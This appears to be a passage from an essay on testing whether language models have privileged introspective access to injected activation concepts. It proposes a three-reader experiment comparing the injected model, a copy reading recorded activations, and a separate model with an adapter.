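In an injection test, the model has to report on its own run without any clues in the text, but usually no other model attempts the same task. A decoding test compares two models, but both receive the vector as an input. It therefore measures how well each model can read a vector, and doesn't test whether a model can find the relevant state in its own processing.

If we add an outsider to an injection test, we have to decide what it may see. If it sees only the text, the injected model wins if it does better than guessing. If it also sees the activations, the comparison can become too easy for the outsider. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, checking the length of ten vectors should reveal nearly every injection, with far less computation than a language model uses. Whether the models have privileged access then depends entirely on whether we count their activations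 as available to others.

A better test would remove such shortcuts and compare three readers. Model A would read the same text on every trial while the researcher injected one of several concepts, or nothing. After adding the vector, the researcher would scale the activation back to its normal length. The answer would be an arbitrary code that changed between trials, such as K for a food and M for an animal, so that A couldn't succeed just by saying the injected word. The readers would be:

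- A itself, reporting at the end of the run in which the injection took place
- a copy of A, which receives the recorded activations in its prompt
- another model, B, which receives the same activations through a well-trained adapter

All three would train on the same number of examples. Suppose A scores 50, the copy 80 and B 74. The copy's 6-point lead over B is the self-advantage in decoding. But A scores 30 points lower than its copy, so being the model in which the state occurs gives it no advantage over reading a recording of that state. If A scored 90 instead, it would have an ability that decoding tests can't detect. The researcher would then repeat the test with B as the target, as in the crossed comparisons.

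With enough training, A might do well. Macar and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned a model to detect up to 95.5% of injections and identify 71.2% of concepts it hadn't trained on, without false alarms. That is far better than any untrained model did in these studies, but Rivera and Africa didn't have a copy or an outside model read the same activations for comparison.

It isn't clear whether anyone has run the full comparison. Lindsey, Macar and colleagues, and Zou and colleagues all questioned the model that received the injection. More recent studies may have compared it with other models.

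Comparing the three readers would test privileged access but not the second-order condition. To test that, the researcher could add trials where the prompt introduces the concept instead of an injection, and ask A which had happened. The researcher could also stop asking about injections and observe whether A checks its work more carefully or expresses more doubt when one occurs. If resetting the same internal features removed both A's reports and its extra caution, it would be harder to argue that those features merely link a cue to a sentence.
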